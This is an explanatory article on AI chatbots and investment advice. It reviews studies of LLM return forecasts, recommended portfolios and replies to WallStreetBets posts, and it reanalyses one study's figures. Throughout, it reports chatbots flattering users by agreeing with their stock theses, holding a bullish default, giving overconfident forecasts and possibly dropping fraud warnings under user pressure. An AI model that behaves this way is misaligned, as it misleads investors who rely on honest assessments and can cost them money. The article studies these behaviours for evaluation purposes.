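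The same error can make investors overoptimistic. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (*Everyday econometricians*, 2023) asked participants to decide whether to invest in projects after seeing the results of earlier ones. The records covered only projects that someone had chosen to invest in, which tended to be better than average. Participants had a full description of the process and still invested too optimistically. The bias was weaker when the process was simpler, but stronger for naive participants when some of the earlier investors were better at choosing, presumably because the visible record then looked even better. If Dana asks for examples of chip makers in a similar position and the assistant lists only those that soared, she sees the same kind of record.

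Theory also suggests that knowing how evidence was filtered matters a lot. In a model from *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs* (Compte, 2023), people who understand how evidence has been censored can keep receiving it without being misled, while less sophisticated people become biased.

A general warning may not supply that understanding. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less convinced that they were in the right. A warning might work better for stocks, where a user's character is not in question. Enke's reminder had more effect, perhaps because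 it directed people to the missing evidence, while the banner described the chatbot.

Consulting other sources helps, but slowly. If the stock is going to lag, honest facts are bad news 60% of the time and good news 40% of the time, so every five contain, on average, only one more bad fact than good. If Dana took the assistant's five facts at face value, she would need about 25 honest facts, on average, to bring her confidence back to 60%. The typical bull's StockTwits feed, about 95% bullish, would make her overconfidence worse. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later model of the same feedback loop, likewise includes the genuineness of sources among the factors that determine whether a user's opinion settles on the objective view or the delusional one.

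Dana could also ask the same assistant for five reasons why the stock will lag. If it finds five, and she takes both lists at face value, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times and then divides them by 1.5 five times. This returns her to 60%, and she doesn't have to estimate how sycophantic the assistant is.

### From a belief to a stake

A standard rule, which the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969, converts a belief about returns into a stake:

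share of wealth in the risky asset = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is the return above that of a safe asset, such as a savings account, and the variance is the volatility squared. Risk aversion is a number that measures how strongly someone dislikes risk. Experimental estimates usually fall between 3 and 10, according to *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019).

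Suppose Dana's risk aversion is 3, the stock's volatility is 30% and the evidence supports an excess return of 4% a year. The rule gives 0.04/(3 × 0.09), or about 15% of her wealth, roughly $7,400. Her planned $30,000 is 60%, which the rule supports only if she expects an excess return of 16.2% a year.

Five one-sided facts could produce an error of about this size. If the stock returns 20 points more than savings when it beats the market and 20 points less when it doesn't, a 60% chance of beating the market gives an expected excess return of 4 points (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20). A 92% chance gives about 17 points, enough to justify a stake of 62%.

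To put a price on the mistake, economists use the certainty equivalent, the safe return that an investor would value as highly as the risky one. As *A Certainty Equivalent Merton Problem* (2021) sets out, this means reducing the average return by an amount that grows with the investor's risk aversion and the portfolio's variance. The loss from holding the wrong share is then:

½ × risk aversion × variance × (actual share − right share)²

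For Dana this is 0.5 × 3 × 0.09 × (0.60 − 0.148)², or about 2.8% of her wealth a year, which is $1,380. That is the cost of the additional risk to someone with her risk aversion, after subtracting the additional return she can expect. If the 4% forecast is right, her account will still earn more on average with $30,000 in the stock, which earns $1,200 a year more than savings would, than with $7,400, which earns only about $300 more. After adjusting for risk, though, her plan is about $1,230 a year worse for her than keeping everything in savings.

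A volatility of 30% is low for a single chip maker. At 50%, the right share is about 5% and the loss is about $5,600 a year. Because the formula squares the error, even a partial correction can greatly reduce the loss. With the original 30%, a belief of 92% leads to a loss of about $1,510 a year. If Dana discounts the replies enough to stop at 75%, the rule gives a stake of 36% and the loss falls to about $310.

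Most investors respond to their beliefs much less than the rule implies. Giglio and colleagues matched 32,198 survey responses from clients of Vanguard, a large American fund company, to the clients' portfolios. Clients who expected a stock-market return one percentage point higher held only 0.8 percentage points more of their wealth in stocks, whereas the rule, with typical values, predicts about 6.25 points more. If Dana responded as weakly as the average client, raising her forecast from 4% to 17% would increase her stake from 15% to about 25%, which would cost her around $70 a year.

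The survey asked about the whole stock market, and someone excited about a single company may react more strongly. The response was also greater among clients who traded often, paid attention to their portfolios and were confident in their forecasts. For an investor with all these traits and a tax-advantaged account, it was about five times the average, close to what the rule predicts. One-sided agreement could therefore cost Dana money both by inflating her forecast and by making her confident enough to act on it.

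## What assistants forecast and recommend when the user states no view

A tester who wants to know whether a chatbot is deferring to Dana must compare its answer to her with the forecast it gives when the user states no view. That forecast may already be too high, in which case it could mislead a hesitant investor as easily as a keen one.

### Forecasts from past returns

The average return of hundreds of stocks is a much better benchmark for a model's forecasts than the return of one. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o's forecasts this way. They removed company names so the model could not simply remember what had happened, and sent each question in a fresh session so nothing about an earlier user could affect the answer.

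They picked 50 months at random between 1926 and 2023, and ten stocks in each. For each stock, they gave GPT-4o five to ten years of monthly returns and asked for the next month's expected return. They also asked for a low figure that the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding.

GPT-4o's 485 usable forecasts averaged 2.0% a month. The same stocks had averaged 1.38% in the data it was given, and they later returned 1.12%. Compounded over a year, those figures are about 27%, 18% and 14%. The gap between forecast and outcome was not statistically significant in this sample because single-month returns are so noisy, though it was significant in an earlier run of 10,000 prompts. The gap between the forecasts and the stocks' own history was significant, and it was widest for stocks with poor records. Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative.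 When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o gave answers that averaged 4.11%, a rate that would turn $10,000 into about $1.26 million.

The range between GPT-4o's low and high figures should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but it did so only 69% of the time. A range taken directly from each stock's past returns would have contained it 78% of the time. Most of the extra misses were on the upside, with 19% of returns above the high figure and 11% below the low one. GPT-4o was too optimistic about the typical month but underestimated how often a stock rises sharply. In an older survey, company finance chiefs gave 80% ranges for the whole market that contained the outcome only 36% of the time.

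GPT-4o also extrapolated, expecting recent winners to keep winning. Chen and colleagues took 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the following week, and gave the model twelve weeks of returns for the same stocks. The latest week had more than ten times as much influence on GPT-4o's ranking as the week before it. For the human contestants, who also knew the companies and the news, it had about three times as much. Stock returns tended to reverse slightly from one week to the next, so extrapolating made the rankings worse.

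The returns themselves might have justified some extrapolation, so the researchers also created series in which a rise usually followed a fall. GPT-4o extrapolated almost as strongly from these as from series with real trends. If Dana's stock has been climbing, a model that extrapolates this way will tend to support her forecast even if she doesn't state it.

GPT-4o's optimism depended on how the researchers presented the data. Its forecasts were above the historical average with a bar chart of returns and below it with a line chart of prices. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, nearly three times the 0.62 points by which its forecasts from plain numbers exceeded the average. So a tester can't correct for a model's optimism by measuring it once and subtracting that amount from every later reply.

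GPT-4o can list the common investor biases, but telling it to avoid them left its return forecasts about as optimistic as before. Warning it specifically that investors wrongly expect trends to continue reduced its extrapolation by only about 30%.

Chen and colleagues also tested o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on whether the American market would rise over the next six months. All three extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o. On a scale from −1 (always bearish) to 1 (always bullish), GPT-4o averaged 0.37, compared with 0.065 for private investors in a long-running survey. GPT-4o's optimism may be justified, since the market has risen over most six-month periods. The inflated return forecasts and narrow ranges come from tests of GPT-4o alone, and newer models may not produce them.

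Larger and newer models may do better, though not on every task. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four companies classic psychology questions and forecasting tasks. On ten questions about beliefs, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer every time, while the smaller Flash model did so on five and an older version on two. When asked to continue an artificial series, GPT-4o and the smaller Claude and Gemini models extrapolated too much, while the larger ones got the persistence about right. But when the models decided how much to invest after seeing a price chart, its visually striking features influenced the larger models more than the smaller ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than any model Bini and colleagues discuss, also still extrapolated in the market test.

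### Four studies of recommended portfolios

People who ask a chatbot about investing usually want to know what to buy, and here the evidence is more divided. Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, and Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, found that chatbots recommend risky, concentrated portfolios. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, and Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, found that the advice is mostly sensible. The four teams asked for different things:

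| | What the prompts asked for | Models | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winder and colleagues | Products to buy with $10,000, with ticker symbols and amounts | ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot, Gemini; later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A fund that holds the whole world's stock market |
| Carlin and colleagues | Stocks to beat a market index over a year, or active management of a portfolio | ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast | The S&P 500 index, and stocks with similar characteristics |
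| Choukhmane and colleagues | How much to spend, and how to divide savings between stocks and safer options | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash | Economic theory, and what people do now |
| Fieberg and colleagues | Portfolios for 64 investor profiles | 32 models from early 2025 or before | Professionally managed portfolios |

Winder and colleagues asked chatbots for investment advice while posing as people aged 15, 30 or 50 with a low, medium or high appetite for risk, and collected 270 replies. The chatbots put over 93% of the stock money into American companies, which make up 59% of a world stock fund used for comparison. More than half of the recommended investments were single stocks or actively managed funds. Up to 28% of the money went into the three most heavily traded stocks of the previous three months, compared with 9% in the world fund. About 95% of the replies included a disclaimer. GPT-4o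 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added as a check, had the same problems, with even more money in the dominant sectors and higher fees.

The portfolios in the study by Carlin and colleagues were narrower still. The researchers have collected recommendations every day since August 2025. According to a summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, chip companies made up 41% of the average portfolio, and Gemini typically held four or five stocks. The portfolios had an average beta of 1.6, so they tended to move 1.6% for every 1% move in the market. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT held about 20 stocks and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia.

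The companies the models picked appeared in nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm. Large companies attract more coverage, so popularity is hard to separate from size, although the researchers' regressions point to media attention as a major driver of the picks. An earlier paper, *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), reported a similar preference for familiar names such as Apple and Microsoft, which persisted despite prompts designed to remove it.

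Over six months, the AI portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7 percentage points. Compared with stocks of similar size, valuation and recent performance, the advantage shrank to 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The models had probably bought types of stock that were doing well, rather than picking the winners within each type.

This makes Dana's case harder to interpret, because a model's praise for her chip maker may not be flattery. If she asked which stocks to buy with her $30,000 and never mentioned her theory, a model following the average pattern would still recommend putting about $12,000 into chip companies.

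Choukhmane and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. They then simulated the finances of 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each simulated year, they took a question from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered in up to 200 words, and a smaller model converted the answer into dollar amounts. Simulated pay changes, job losses and market returns then determined the person's finances for the next year.

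In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 asks for a smart, fairly safe way to start investing. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, paying off expensive debt and a broad index fund. The advice converts to $1,000 in safe assets, $5,633 in diversified stock funds and nothing in individual stocks.

The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save while they work, draw on their savings in retirement and reduce investment risk as they age. Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to the theory. A third of respondents owned no stocks, whereas more than 99% of the simulated people would own some. Stocks averaged about 65% of the simulated portfolios, and the share fell after age 45. Individual stocks made up only 2% to 3% of the wealth of those who held any. Of the replies, 83% discussed keeping money readily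 available, which only 6% of respondents had mentioned. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results.

Choukhmane and colleagues point out that chatbots might instead have reinforced people's existing habits or told them what they wanted to hear. Their results are reassuring for ordinary questions about savings but much less informative about Dana, because respondents were asked to write about stocks versus safer options and fewer than 3% named a particular investment product.

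Fieberg and colleagues varied the investor rather than the wording, using 64 profiles that differed in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and experience. The models generally gave suitable advice, and the larger ones responded more to the investor's circumstances. The recommended portfolios' past performance matched that of professionally managed ones, but this is weak evidence of skill because a model may favour companies whose past success appears in its training data. Carlin and colleagues avoided this problem by recording each recommendation before anyone knew the result.

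### Why the studies disagree

Model generation can't be the main explanation, because Carlin and colleagues and Choukhmane and colleagues both included GPT-5.2. The question probably matters most. Nobody can beat an index by holding all of it, so a model that accepts a request to beat the market has to choose something narrower. A good adviser might question the request, but the concentration comes partly from the user. Asking how to divide savings between stocks and safer options already points towards funds and bonds. Winder and colleagues' question falls in between, and so do the resulting portfolios. It allows any product but requires ticker symbols, which savings accounts don't have.

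The studies' different standards add to the disagreement. Suppose a chatbot recommends 65% in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and 35% in government bonds. Choukhmane and colleagues would count the stock portion as diversified, but Winder and colleagues would count it as a geographical risk because all of it is in the United States. Winder and colleagues' measure of sector concentration also gave some cautious advice a worse score. Copilot put over 46% of the money for low-risk investors into what the researchers classed as government activities, mostly bond funds, which raised its concentration score.

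A world index fund is also a demanding comparison. A portfolio can fall short of it and still be better than what the investor would otherwise have bought. Clients of the Canadian advisers whom Linnainmaa and colleagues studied held only 1.5% of their money in passive funds. The chatbots in *Biased echoes* put a much larger share into them, even though more than half of their recommendations were active. This isn't quite fair to the advisers, because cheap index funds had become far more popular by the time the chatbots were tested.

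Newer models may well give better advice on ordinary savings questions, but the models in Carlin and colleagues' study were still picking concentrated portfolios in late 2025. The newest models in the four studies date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. No team put both kinds of question to the same model under the same settings, which would be an easy way to separate the effect of the question from that of the model.

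The effect of the question could also distort a test for sycophancy. If a tester compares the replies to "I'm sure this chip stock will double" and "What should I do with my savings?", much of the apparent deference may arise because one prompt is about a stock and the other is about a household's finances.

### When academics write the question

Choukhmane and colleagues also wrote their own prompt to replace their respondents' questions. In it, they gave GPT-5.2 the person's age, income, job history and account balances, along with assumptions about investment returns, tax and Social Security. They told the model to act as a professional adviser and referred to life-cycle planning and portfolio theory.

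The advice on spending and saving improved when the model was given the academic question instead of the respondents' own questions. The share of recommended saving rates that were multiples of 10%, a sign that the model was relying on rules of thumb, fell from 31% to 15%. People who lost their jobs also cut their spending less. Under the original advice, they cut it by about half, even when they had plenty of savings.

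Both versions recommended broadly similar portfolios, and neither corrected a portfolio after market moves had changed its mix of assets. If someone has 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds, and stocks rise by half while bonds stay flat, stocks become 69% of the portfolio. GPT-5.2's advice typically left this drift in place, probably because it focused on where to put new savings. An investor who has gained from a rising market would get little encouragement to reduce risk.

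Smaller differences in wording also affected the recommendations, even when users stated no opinion. Men mentioned stocks and investment strategies more often in their questions, while women more often mentioned debt and bank deposits. To separate the effect of wording from that of gender, the researchers took questions that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Women's wording lowered the recommended share of risky assets by 0.9 percentage points, and the female label lowered it by another 0.5. For individual stocks, cryptocurrency and metals, the difference was tiny and came entirely from the wording.

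An assistant that infers from a user's vocabulary how much risk they want is not necessarily being sycophantic, since a human adviser might do the same. This means a question can signal an appetite for risk without expressing a view. Fieberg and colleagues found no evidence of gender discrimination, but a half-point effect would be easy to miss.

De Silva told Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, that "the way you write the questions matters a ton." He also warned that AI companies may have an incentive to steer people towards certain products, which would create a conflict of interest like that of advisers on commission.

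Better questions also improve stock picking somewhat. When Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management, the American share of the stock money fell by more than 10 percentage points, to about 80%, and the concentration in heavily traded stocks fell to about the world fund's level. Asking it only to avoid management fees helped much less, and over 48% of the money still went into active funds or single stocks. When asked for socially responsible investments, the chatbot picked more individual stocks and favoured utilities.

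In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with a plain question, a structured prompt and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' answers repeatedly contained financial misconceptions and outdated or invented information. With suitable guidance and supervision, the models showed some capacity to beat the market, but investors who can provide that guidance and supervision probably need the models less.

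Telling the model more about one's finances may not be enough either. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* tested leading models on the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, using each country's own language. The advice depended on the model but hardly on the country, although the explanations referred to local conditions. It also did not account for the household's assets and debts, even when the question stated them. Choukhmane and colleagues' more favourable results suggest that this varies with the task. But if Dana asks which stocks to buy and mentions that she has $50,000 and no other reserve, she can't assume that the size of the recommended stake takes her finances into account.

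## Chatbot and human replies to the same WallStreetBets posts

To separate sycophancy from a bullish default, researchers can compare a model's replies to people who argue that a stock will rise with its replies to people who argue that it will fall. r/WallStreetBets, where Hirshleifer and colleagues found AI-written posts, has both kinds of post, along with other users' original replies. In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025) had a chatbot answer thousands of the same posts. They conclude in the July 2026 version that the chatbot was more bullish than the forum's users even when replying to posts that predicted a fall, which agreement alone would not explain.

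### The posts, the replies and the probe

The researchers took posts from 2013 to 2022 with the tag "Due Diligence", which marks a reasoned case about a stock, and kept the 28,922 they could match to a single listed company. Of these, 15,206 had at least one human reply to the post itself rather than to another comment, and about half of those had exactly one such reply.

The researchers gave each post to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, and asked it to reply naturally, as if it were taking part in the discussion. They generated two replies per post at each of three temperatures (settings that control how random the wording is) and capped each reply at 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words. They then repeated the process with "You are a professional investor" added to the start of the prompt.

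Dana would ask a chatbot to check her reasoning, not to chat like a forum member as in the study. A 90-word reply also leaves little room for a warning about risk. The study is therefore better evidence of what chatbots contribute to a discussion than of how they advise a client.

To score the replies, the researchers used a language model as a probe. They showed it a text and asked whether the stock was more likely to go up (A) or down (B) in the short run. Instead of taking the one-letter answer, they read off the raw scores, or logits, that the model computes for A and B before it answers, and turned them into a probability:

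score = e^(logit of A) / (e^(logit of A) + e^(logit of B))

If the logit for A is higher by 2, the score is 0.88. The researchers scored each post alone and then with a reply attached. The reply's shift is the second score minus the first. If Dana's post scored 0.80 alone and 0.60 with a sceptical comment, the comment's shift would be −0.20. Where a post had several human replies, the researchers averaged the scores.

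The probe has no neutral option, so a joke or an insult gets a score even if it implies nothing about the price. The researchers don't report comparing the scores with human readers' judgements, though they could have used the hand-annotated due-diligence posts that accompany *Wisdom of the Crowds or Ignorance of the Masses?* (2023), an earlier study of the forum.

### Bullish chatbot or sceptical forum?

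The chat model that wrote the replies also provided the main scores of how bullish each conversation was. On average, a chatbot reply made the conversation more bullish, raising the score from 0.63 for the post alone to 0.66, while human replies made it more bearish, lowering the score to 0.40. The gap between the two was about 0.265.

The human replies account for 88% of that gap, since replies that left every score unchanged would still have been 0.234 more bullish than the human ones. The chatbot may therefore look bullish mainly because people on WallStreetBets like to criticize each other's ideas.

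The researchers also scored everything with a second probe, the base model, which is the text predictor that Mistral's developers started from before post-training. They had the base model write replies too. Averaged over the three temperatures, the shifts were:

| Who wrote the replies | Shift, chat-model probe | Shift, base-model probe |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users | −0.23 | +0.07 |
| Chat model | +0.03 | +0.17 |
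| Base model | −0.01 | +0.09 |

On the second probe, the human replies made the posts more bullish, so whether the forum appears sceptical depends on the probe. An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *From Disagreement to Disruption* (Balasubramaniam and Sabat, 2025), also casts doubt on the forum's scepticism. It used ChatGPT to rate how strongly comments on GameStop posts disagreed with what they replied to. Direct replies to a post showed relatively little disagreement, except during the trading frenzy of January 2021.

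The chat model's replies scored more bullish than the human ones on both probes, so the ranking is more robust than the size of the gap. At the highest temperature, both probes showed an upward shift in the chatbot's reply for 39% of posts, against 17% for human replies, and a downward shift for 8% and 25% respectively. For the remaining posts, more than half in each case, the two probes gave different directions.

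Another doubt is that the probe comes from the same family as the chatbot, and a model might score its own style of writing as more bullish. If that explained the result, the base model's replies should look especially bullish on the base-model probe, but they scored only 0.02 above the human replies, the smallest gap in the study. The two probes could still share other errors, because both were trained on the same text.

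These scores also don't directly measure anyone's beliefs. No investor in the study read the chatbot's replies, so the gap between chatbot and human replies can't show that the chatbot reinforced anyone's optimism. The gap doesn't measure overoptimism either, because it compares the chatbot's replies with what forum users wrote, not with what the evidence about each company supported.

### Replies to people who expect a fall

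Most of the posts scored as bullish, so a chatbot that agreed with everyone would look bullish on average. Balasubramaniam and colleagues therefore called a post bullish if it scored above 0.5 on the base-model probe and bearish otherwise. If the chatbot merely agreed with authors more than humans did, they argue, it should be more bullish than the humans on bullish posts and more bearish on bearish ones. They also ran a check on 2,000 posts with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which both wrote the replies and scored them. The gaps between chatbot and human replies were:

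| Replies from | Probe | Bullish posts | Bearish posts | Bearish gap as a share of bullish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral chat model | Chat model | +0.262 | +0.269 | 103% |
| Mistral chat model | Base model | +0.112 | +0.100 | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | +0.563 | +0.172 | 31% |

The researchers say in the main text that Mistral's bearish gap is 85% to 90% of its bullish gap, but their appendix supports this only for the base-model probe. With the chat-model probe, the bearish gap is slightly larger than the bullish one. The main text gives this chat-model bearish gap as +0.133, but the appendix gives +0.269 and a separate breakdown by temperature gives 0.267 to 0.272, so +0.133 is probably a mistake. Correcting it helps the researchers' case, because 0.133 would be only half the bullish gap.

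A bigger problem with the argument is that agreement alone could make a chatbot more bullish than humans. Suppose forum users' replies always score 0.2 lower than the post, whatever it argues, while a chatbot echoes the author and matches the post's score. The chatbot will then be 0.2 more bullish than the humans on bullish and bearish posts alike, even though it has no bullish default. The chat-model probe's results look a lot like this.

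The base-model probe is better evidence for a default. In that probe, a chatbot that echoed posts would show a positive gap on bearish posts only if human replies had lowered those posts' scores further. That seems unlikely, since human replies raised the average score and a low score has less room to fall.

Many of the bearish posts were also only slightly bearish. A quarter of all posts scored below 0.45 on the base-model probe, but only a tenth below 0.34, so a chatbot often had little pessimism to agree with. The appendix divides the posts into thirds by how far their score was from 0.5. Among the third of posts closest to 0.5, the gap on the base-model probe was 0.107 for both bullish and bearish posts. Among the furthest third, it was 0.116 for bullish posts and 0.086 for bearish ones. Chatbots that were bullish by default and agreed slightly with each post would produce this pattern,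 though the pattern doesn't appear on the chat-model probe.

Agreement is much easier to see in GPT-4o-mini. Its results share only their sign with Mistral's, although Balasubramaniam and colleagues say the two have the same structure. GPT-4o-mini's gap was more than three times as large on bullish posts as on bearish ones, so its replies followed the author's view much more closely than the human replies did. If agreement raises the gap on bullish posts by as much as it lowers it on bearish ones, it accounts for about 0.20 in either direction, and the remaining 0.37 or so is constant. The constant part includes both the model's default and any scepticism among the humans.

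The contrast with Mistral may come partly from how the posts were sorted. GPT-4o-mini's test used its own scores to identify bearish posts, and if it sorted them more accurately than Mistral's base model did, any agreement would show up more clearly. Agreement in financial tasks also seems to depend on how the model receives the user's view. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly withstood a user's rebuttals, but that most failed when the user's stated preferences contradicted the right answer.

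The claim that the models do more than agree therefore holds up reasonably well, because a purely agreeable model should not be more bullish than people on bearish posts unless those people were very sceptical. The evidence doesn't rule out sycophancy alongside a bullish default, and for GPT-4o-mini it points to both.

### A rule for combining default and agreement

Balasubramaniam and colleagues describe the chatbot's behaviour with a simple formula. It uses five quantities:

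- r is how bullish the user's thesis is, from 0 to 1.
- p0 is the model's default, the chance of a rise it would assign before taking the user's thesis into account.
- τ (tau) is the weight on the user's thesis, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (adopt it completely).
- γ (gamma) is the pull towards decisive language, from 0 up to but not including 1.
- m(r) is how bullish the reply is.

The model first blends its default with the user's view, giving an assessment of (1 − τ)p0 + τr. It then picks the reply that does best on two criteria. One is accuracy, with a penalty equal to the squared distance between the reply and what happens (1 for a rise, 0 for a fall). The other is decisiveness, with a reward of γ times the squared distance between the reply and ½. The best reply is:

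m(r) = ((1 − τ)p0 + τr − γ/2) / (1 − γ)

The reply's distance from ½ is the assessment's distance from ½ divided by 1 − γ. When γ is 0.3, the reply is about 43% further from ½ than the assessment, in the same direction. Decisiveness therefore exaggerates a bullish assessment but can't make a neutral or bearish one bullish.

Suppose Dana's thesis is 0.8, a sceptic's is 0.3, and γ is 0.3 throughout. These values are illustrative, since the researchers don't estimate them.

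| Kind of model | Reply to the sceptic (0.3) | Reply to Dana (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Bullish default (p0 = 0.7, τ = 0.4) | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Neutral default (p0 = 0.5, τ = 0.4) | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Pure agreement (τ = 1) | 0.21 | 0.93 |

The model with a neutral default partly agrees with both users but still moderates them, because each reply is closer to the middle than the user's own view. Raising the default to 0.7 makes both replies 0.17 more bullish. Dana then gets a reply slightly more bullish than what she wrote, and the sceptic is told that the stock will probably rise. Pure agreement moves the two users' views further apart and is the worst of the three for Dana.

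A pessimistic user can therefore help test whether a model's optimism comes from agreeing with users. If Dana put the sceptic's case to the assistant in a fresh conversation and still got a bullish reply, agreement with her could not be the reason. She still would not know whether the optimism was justified.

Replies alone cannot determine all the parameters in the formula. A model with p0 = 0.9, τ = 0.57 and no preference for decisive language (γ = 0) would also give 0.56 to the sceptic and 0.84 to Dana. Both models would give the same reply to every other thesis as well, because they follow the same straight line. They need different remedies, though, because training a model to hedge more would help with the first but not the second.

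To show that decisive language plays a part, the researchers counted 11 terms such as "clearly", "definitely" and "bottom line". The chat model used them 0.30 times per 100 words and the base model 0.10 times. At the replies' average length, that is about one term in every five chat-model replies and one in every eleven base-model replies. The difference is statistically significant, but it seems too small to explain much of the gap, because most replies from either model contained none of these terms.

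### The effects of post-training and a professional role

The base model and the chat model share a design and first-stage training text, so a difference between their replies should come from post-training or the chat format that goes with it. The chat model was more bullish than the base model at every temperature and on both probes, but the share of its gap with humans that appeared only after post-training depended heavily on the probe. That share was about 80% on the base-model probe, where the gap was 0.022 for the base model and 0.108 for the chat model. It was about 17% on the chat-model probe, where the gaps were 0.221 and 0.265.

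This model is a poor test of whether training on users' approval caused the extra bullishness. In *Mistral 7B*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning the chat model on public instruction datasets and call it a "simple and preliminary demonstration". They mention no stage of training on human ratings. The model may have learned some approval-seeking from those datasets, but the comparison mainly shows what happens when a text predictor learns to answer like an assistant.

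Current assistants are far larger than Mistral and have had much more post-training, so its results are weak evidence of whether the gap would be larger or smaller today. GPT-4o-mini is a more typical commercial product, but it is also a small model from an earlier generation.

Telling the chat model that it was a professional investor reduced its gap with humans by 14%, from 0.265 to 0.228. Measured with the base-model probe, the gap fell by 27%, from 0.108 to 0.079. Telling the base model the same thing did not reduce its gap on average, which suggests that a model must learn to follow instructions before a role affects its tone.

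The prompt seems to have made the chat model less bullish rather than less agreeable. In the formula, cutting τ from 0.4 to 0.2 while leaving the default at 0.7 would lower the reply to Dana from 0.84 to 0.81 but raise the reply to the sceptic from 0.56 to 0.67, because the sceptic's view would count for less and the model's bullish default for more. The actual replies became less bullish for both groups. The chat-model probe measured drops of 0.033 on bullish posts and 0.043 on bearish ones, and the other probe measured drops of about 0.03 on each. A lower default would produce this pattern, and so would less decisive language if the model's assessments leaned bullish to begin with.

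A single sentence is easy to add, and the researchers tried only this one. An instruction to look for reasons the stock might fall could have a larger effect than a job title. It could also make a model disagree with well-founded optimism, and that would count as an improvement in a comparison with forum comments.

### Do the bullish replies predict returns?

Balasubramaniam and colleagues also tested whether a post's score, with the chatbot's reply attached, was related to the stock's later return. They compared each stock with its own average and with other stocks on the same date. A score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with a one-day return 1.64 percentage points higher. The association was strongest over one to five days and had faded by the tenth. The corresponding differences were 0.75 percentage points for posts without a reply and 1.10 for posts with human replies, but neither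 was significant at the 5% level.

The human figure comes from about half as many posts as the chatbot's, because the rest had no human replies. When the researchers restricted the chatbot's signal to posts that people had answered, its figure fell to 1.04, almost the same as the human one but more precisely estimated. The original gap between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that the chatbot's replies are more informative.

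The association may also have little to do with prediction. The researchers matched about 83% of posts to the same day's return, which can include the price move that prompted the post. The association disappeared for posts matched to the next day or later, with an estimate of −0.79 that is well within the range of chance. It was also absent among smaller companies.

*Place Your Bets?*, a study of the forum's due-diligence recommendations, found that they predicted returns before the GameStop squeeze but not afterwards. In the later study, the chatbot's signal performed best in 2021, the year of the squeeze, and showed no effect before 2020, though only 933 posts date from that period. The two studies measure different signals, but the difference in timing is another reason to suspect that the chatbot's signal reflected price moves already under way.

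Mistral also released the model after the last of these posts, so its training text may have covered what later happened to the companies. As a partial check, the researchers added the base model's signal to the same regression, since the two models would share most of that hindsight. The chat model's signal remained significant over one and two days. Balasubramaniam and colleagues call all of these results descriptive and don't claim that anyone could have traded on them.

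Even a reliable association between the chatbot's scores and returns would not show that its level of optimism was right. Adding 0.2 to every score would leave the association unchanged, because the regression depends only on differences between posts' scores. A chatbot could rank stocks quite well and still be far too bullish about all of them. Testing its level of optimism would require checking whether stocks with a score of 0.8 later rose about 80% of the time.

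## Do models give way when an investor pushes? Two tests

The chatbots in the forum study replied to each post only once. In an ordinary conversation, an investor who dislikes the first answer can argue with it, and a warning does little good if the model drops it in the next reply. Two studies from April 2026 tested how well models resist this pressure. Powdthavee played a keen investor and pressed models to approve of bad investments. Zhao and colleagues at the AI company Writer tried to get models to abandon correct answers about company accounts, either by arguing or by giving them notes on the user's preferences.

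### Fraud warnings under pressure

Powdthavee wrote descriptions of twelve investments. Three were ordinary funds, such as one that tracks the S&P 500. Three were legitimate but risky: an unregulated lending platform, a heavily indebted property company and a junk bond fund. The other six were frauds or close to it. One private fund claimed to earn 40% a year with almost no volatility, and another, modelled on Bernard Madoff's scheme, had supposedly gone nine years without a loss.

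Half of the conversations opened neutrally, with a user who wanted an honest assessment before investing $10,000. In the other half, the user called the opportunity exciting and said they were "already fairly keen on this one". In both cases, the user asked whether the investment was legitimate, what the red flags were and whether the model would recommend it. The user then pushed twice. In the second message, they might mention their own research or a friend who had invested and was happy, and in the third they asked the model to justify or reconsider its view.

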